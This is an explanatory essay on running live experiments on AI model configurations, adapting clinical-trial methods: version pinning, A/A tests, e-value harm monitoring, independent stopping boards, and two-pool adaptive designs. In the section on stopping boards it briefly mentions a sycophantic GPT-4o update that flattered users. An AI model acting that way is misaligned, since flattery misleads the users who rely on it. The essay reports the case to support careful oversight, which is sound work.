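With version pinning, the developer records every part of a configuration, including the surrounding software, under one identifier and keeps it fixed for the length of the test. Any edit creates a new identifier and a new arm. The decline in Claude Code is a good argument for this strict rule. Anthropic found that its three changes, each affecting different users on a different schedule, together looked like a broad and inconsistent loss of quality. At first its staff had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. If an edit can't wait, such as a security fix, the developer can apply it to every arm at once and treat what follows as a new period in the analysis.

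A candidate should also go through a soak period, in which a small group uses it while engineers watch for faults. The soak has to last long enough for even the slowest faults it is meant to catch to appear. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning appeared only when someone returned to a session after an hour, so a soak made up of short sessions would have missed it, however many people took part.

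The developer then writes down the reward and the harm outcomes separately, with rules for doubtful cases. Software can flag possible harms, but people should check each flag without knowing which arm it came from. In a test of 67,200 conversations, the imperfect detector from the earlier harm example would produce about 730 flags, which a small team could read. Once people have removed the false alarms, the harms the detector misses lengthen the test by only about a ninth.

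Simulation comes next. ICH wants the comparison to include a benchmark design whose behaviour statisticians already understand, such as a fixed split, and points out that the spread of results may matter as well as the average. Three scenarios are essential for an AI test:

- The arms do not differ at all. The developer counts how often the design declares a difference anyway. With 10,000 simulated tests, the estimate of a 5 percent error rate is accurate to about 0.4 percentage points.
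- Success rates drift, in one version by the same amount in every arm and in another version in only one of them. The company's own logs can supply realistic daily and weekly patterns.
- One arm does rare harm. The developer counts the people harmed before the test stops, which is the figure a board most needs when it decides whether to approve the design.

Robertson and colleagues also describe a simple measure of imbalance, which is an arm's final share of participants minus its share under an even split. It is worth recording in each scenario.

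### Two identical arms

Software companies call a comparison of two identical arms an A/A test. A developer can run one on live traffic or on an old log from a single configuration. With a log, the allocation code assigns the recorded requests to two imaginary arms. The outcomes do not depend on these labels, so no user has to take part, and the log already contains any real drift. If the developer repeats this on 200 separate stretches of log, testing at the 5 percent significance level, about ten should show a significant difference. Seventeen or more would occur by chance less than 3 percent of the time, and would suggest a fault in the analysis or the allocation rule.

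A replay can't test the servers, so the live experiment should also run two copies of the current configuration over different routes. If a routing fault lowers one copy's success rate from 80 to 75.2 percent, as in the example based on Claude's misrouted requests, about 1,200 requests to each copy are usually enough to detect it. If the copies' success rates are similar, the analyst can pool them as one control arm, so the check adds very little overhead.

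Even the raw user counts can reveal a fault. If 67,200 users are split evenly between two arms, each should get 33,600, give or take about 260. An arm that is 500 short has probably lost users to a fault, and if those users were the ones whose sessions crashed, the remaining data will make the arm look better than it is.

### Running the test

The test starts by splitting traffic equally among the arms, and every arm keeps a minimum share until the test ends. The current configuration serves as the concurrent control. Villar and colleagues protected only the control's share. An AI developer should also protect the candidates' shares, because a candidate with a lower thumbs-up rate may still be the safest.

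Allocation probabilities change at most once a day, and only for new users. Existing users stay in their assigned arm unless the board stops it. The system logs the probability that applied when each user joined and the server that handled each request.

Changing traffic shares in coarse steps is better than setting them to exact probabilities. ICH recommends rules under which a wide range of interim results leads to the same change, so that people who see the change can infer little about the results. An AI product team could limit shares to steps such as 50, 80 and 95 percent. A product manager who sees 80 percent on a dashboard would then learn less about which configuration is winning and have less reason to promote it early.

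### Who can stop the test

In a drug trial, an independent data monitoring committee sees the results of each arm while the company does not. ICH recommends that the committee include a statistician with experience of interim monitoring and that a separate statistical group prepare the committee's reports. If the company needs access to the results, it has to justify the exception and record who saw what.

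The committee can also exercise judgement, which an allocation rule cannot do. ICH describes a trial designed to choose between two doses by effectiveness. At the interim analysis, the doses work about equally well, but the higher one shows an unexpected safety problem. A committee can choose the lower dose, provided that the planned analysis allows for departures from the rule. The testers who disliked the sycophantic update to GPT-4o were in a similar position, but had no power to overrule the ratings.

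Such committees normally make recommendations, and the sponsor decides. For AI tests, it would be sensible to let the board halt an arm itself. A company can return every user to the old configuration within minutes, so a week spent discussing a recommendation could easily be the most harmful part of the experiment. A wrongful halt loses some reward and some data, but the test can usually resume. The board would still depend on the company's records. A board for the GPT-4o test would have had no figures on sycophancy, because OpenAI did not measure it.

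### Monitoring harm at every moment

The board should be able to check for harms before the experiment ends, but an ordinary significance test will eventually give a false alarm if people repeat it often enough. Always-valid methods limit the chance of a false alarm however often the board checks. One of them, the e-value, works like a bet against the hypothesis being tested.

Suppose an experiment splits users evenly between configurations A and B, and someone starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the next harm will come from B. The stake rises by a third after each harm from B and falls by a third after each harm from A. If the configurations are equally harmful, the next harm is equally likely to come from either, so the stake does not grow on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If the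 board raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 20, it can check after every harm, for years if necessary, with at most a 5 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The size of the bet depends on r, the ratio of harm rates that the developer wants to detect. After x harms from B and y from A, the e-value is

E = rˣ / ((1 + r)/2)ˣ⁺ʸ.

For a doubled harm rate, r is 2. With ten harms from B and five from A, E is 2¹⁰/1.5¹⁵, or 2.3, which is weak evidence. If A's count stays at five, the alarm sounds on B's eighteenth harm, when E reaches 23. If B does double the rate, from 0.07 to 0.14 percent of conversations, the alarm sounds after about 55 harms on average, or 53,000 conversations split evenly between A and B. A one-sided test with a single planned look would need about as many conversations for 80 percent power. The e-value method may take much longer in an unlucky run, but it can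 also stop a bad test early.

This method needs no estimate of the normal harm rate, unlike the vaccine tests that compare new cases with old records. If the arms are equally harmful, an exam season that doubles the rate in both doesn't move the test toward an alarm. The method does require counting each affected user only once, because repeated complaints from one person aren't independent.

A bet on doubling can miss a smaller increase. If B's harm rate is higher than A's but less than about 1.4 times as high, the stake tends to shrink. The developer can run three bets, for ratios of 1.3, 2 and 5, and use their average, which is also a valid e-value. Averaging causes some delay. If the other two bets have lost everything, the doubling bet must reach 60 instead of 20, which takes about 19 more harms on average.

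A confidence sequence uses the same idea to give a range for the ratio. Let q be the long-run share of harms that come from B under an even split, so that q/(1 − q) is B's harm rate divided by A's. One standard 95 percent confidence sequence contains every q for which

x! y! / ((x + y + 1)! qˣ(1 − q)ʸ) < 20.

After 20 harms from B and five from A, q is between 0.51 and 0.96, so B's harm rate is between 1.03 and 25 times A's. That range is very wide, but the board can recalculate it after each case, and the probability that every range contains the true ratio is still at least 95 percent.

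None of this should delay action on an obvious disaster. If a configuration deletes a hospital's records, the board should stop that arm after one case.

### A design with two pools

A developer can get a bandit's benefits and still keep a fair comparison by randomly dividing users into two pools. The measurement pool gets 20 percent of traffic, split evenly between the arms for the whole experiment. The adaptive pool gets the other 80 percent, and Thompson sampling assigns its users to arms.

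In an example with the same two configurations, A gets thumbs-up in 49 percent of conversations and does harm in 0.07 percent, while B gets thumbs-up in 51 percent and does harm in 0.14 percent. Each user has one conversation, and harms are detected immediately. Both pools split traffic evenly between A and B for the first 13,600 conversations, about as many as it takes to see that B is more popular. The adaptive pool then sends nearly everyone to B, so A keeps about 10 percent of all traffic.

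The harm comparison needs 67,200 conversations in an even split. Because the even split receives 20 percent of traffic, collecting them takes 67,200/0.2 = 336,000 conversations in all. A test that gave A only 2 percent of traffic would need about 583,000, or closer to 900,000 with an exact test.

The measurement pool sends 33,600 conversations to A, which loses about 670 thumbs-up compared with sending them all to B. The initial even split in the adaptive pool loses about 110 more. Together, these losses are under half a percent of a total of roughly 171,000 thumbs-up. If A received 2 percent of the same 336,000 conversations, the loss would be about 130, so getting the better safety data means about 650 fewer thumbs-up.

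Drift doesn't bias the comparison in the measurement pool as long as it affects both arms equally, because neither arm gets a larger share of the better weeks.

The developer can also get an answer sooner by using both pools. The adaptive pool gives a very precise estimate of B's harm rate, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from A. Comparing the arms day by day across all the data would take about 200,000 conversations, even with an exact test. This analysis relies on accurate logs of every change in the allocation, whereas the measurement pool gives a fair answer even if the adaptive pool's records are poor. It seems best to plan on the measurement pool alone and treat the combined analysis as an early indication.

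In real use, correlated outcomes from the same user increase the number of conversations needed. If each user has ten conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the harm comparison needs 94,000 conversations per arm, and the total rises to 940,000. Testing more candidates also increases the total. With five arms, each gets 4 percent of traffic from the measurement pool, so it takes 840,000 total conversations to give each arm 33,600.

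Waiting for harms to surface causes more trouble. Suppose the service gets 24,000 new users a day and harms take up to two weeks to surface. The 336,000th user joins on day 14, but the board cannot complete the comparison until day 28. On day 14 it has complete results only for first-day users. By then the adaptive pool has been sending nearly everyone to B for about 13 days.

### After the test

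The analyst compares the arms within each batch and combines the results with weights fixed in advance, as ICH suggests for the stages of a trial. With J batches of equal planned size and a standardised difference Z in each (the difference divided by its standard error), the combined score is

(Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_J)/√J.

Five daily scores of 1.1, 0.4, 1.6, 0.9 and 1.2 add up to 5.2, and dividing by √5 gives 2.33, which exceeds the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Because nobody can change a batch's weight after seeing its results, the shifting allocation does not distort the error rate. Villar and colleagues cite a simulation study by Theodore Karrison and others in which every arm's success rate rose by 12 points during a trial with three interim analyses. The ordinary analysis produced unacceptably many false positives, and comparing patients within each stage removed the excess.

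Averaging can also hide differences between days. If four days favour B and the fifth strongly favours A, the developer should find out what happened on the fifth day before quoting a combined score. For each arm's overall success rate, the analyst adds an inverse-probability-weighted estimate, with an interval suited to adaptive data. If an arm recorded no harms, weighting can't improve the estimate of its harm rate, which stays at zero whatever the weights.

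Some results arrive after the decision to stop. When a trial ends early, ICH asks for one analysis of the data behind the decision and another that adds the later results. An AI developer should likewise report results with and without the users who were still in their waiting period when the experiment stopped, and explain any difference.

The next step is a fresh test of the winner against the current configuration, with new users split evenly between the two. This test is most valuable when the winner beat many candidates, because the best of ten similar records is probably due to luck. If there were only two arms and the measurement pool already compared them fairly, there is less selection bias to correct, and a second test of the same size may not be worth another 67,200 conversations.

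The final report covers every arm, including those that lost. For each configuration, it gives the identifier, the share of traffic over time, and the reward and harms in each period. It also gives the reason the test stopped. Medical reports are a poor guide, since few of those that Wilson and colleagues examined gave the allocation ratios. Publication has a commercial cost, and a company can still hide a whole test. Filing the plan with the independent board before the first user joins would at least leave a record that the test took place.

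### When a plain A/B test is better

The adaptive pool is hard to defend when there are two arms and a serious question about harm. If B doubles the harm rate, the alarm goes off on average after 53,000 conversations in the measurement pool, or about 265,000 overall. By then B has handled nearly 240,000 conversations and caused about 165 more harms than A would have.

Suppose the developer keeps the measurement pool but leaves the other 80 percent of users on A, the current configuration. This is a plain A/B test on a fifth of the traffic. The alarm comes just as soon, but B has caused only about 19 extra harms by then. The developer gives up about 4,200 thumbs-up in the meantime, or 29 for each harm avoided. If there is only a one in ten chance that B is more harmful, the developer gives up an average of about 290 thumbs-up for each harm avoided. That still seems worthwhile if the harm is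 a psychiatric crisis, though perhaps not if it is a rude reply.

Delayed harms strengthen the case for a fixed split. ICH notes that adaptive designs may be unsuitable when participants enrol quickly relative to the time needed to measure their outcomes. An experiment on a popular chatbot is an extreme example, because it may enrol millions of people before the first delayed harm appears.

The two-pool design is more useful once the arms have passed a harm comparison, or when the outcomes that matter show up within minutes. Suppose a service with a million conversations a day runs a two-week test of two configurations it already considers equally safe. An even split of all traffic would put 7 million conversations on A and lose 140,000 thumbs-up. With two pools, A would get about 1.4 million conversations and the loss would be about 28,000. A company that permanently routes requests among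 several models could keep a measurement pool indefinitely, since a router's ordinary records don't allow a fair comparison. Even then, a new model should begin with a limited release under a fixed budget for losses, similar to the rule Li and colleagues tested at LinkedIn.

### When no live test is justified

In a test powered to detect a doubled harm rate, about 71 users can be expected to be harmed, 47 on B and 24 on A. If everyone stayed on A, about 24 fewer users would be harmed. A board might accept that if the harm is bad restaurant advice, but it should refuse if the harm is death. The developer would then have to rely on laboratory tests, simulated users and shadow tests, in which nobody acts on the candidate's answers. If those are inconclusive, the developer can keep the old configuration.

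A live test is also of little use when a harm is too rare for it to detect. Distinguishing a rate of one case per million conversations from a rate of two per million would take about 47 million conversations, which a small product will never have. The developer may still release the configuration on other evidence, with monitoring, but shouldn't present a few weeks of testing without an incident as proof that the harm does not occur.

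A larger sample does not justify testing a configuration if it can irreversibly send money or delete files, if its risks fall on people outside the conversation, such as job applicants, or if its only advantage is a lower running cost. The company can still look for a cheaper configuration, but it should first have good evidence, from sources other than live use, that users will be no worse off.
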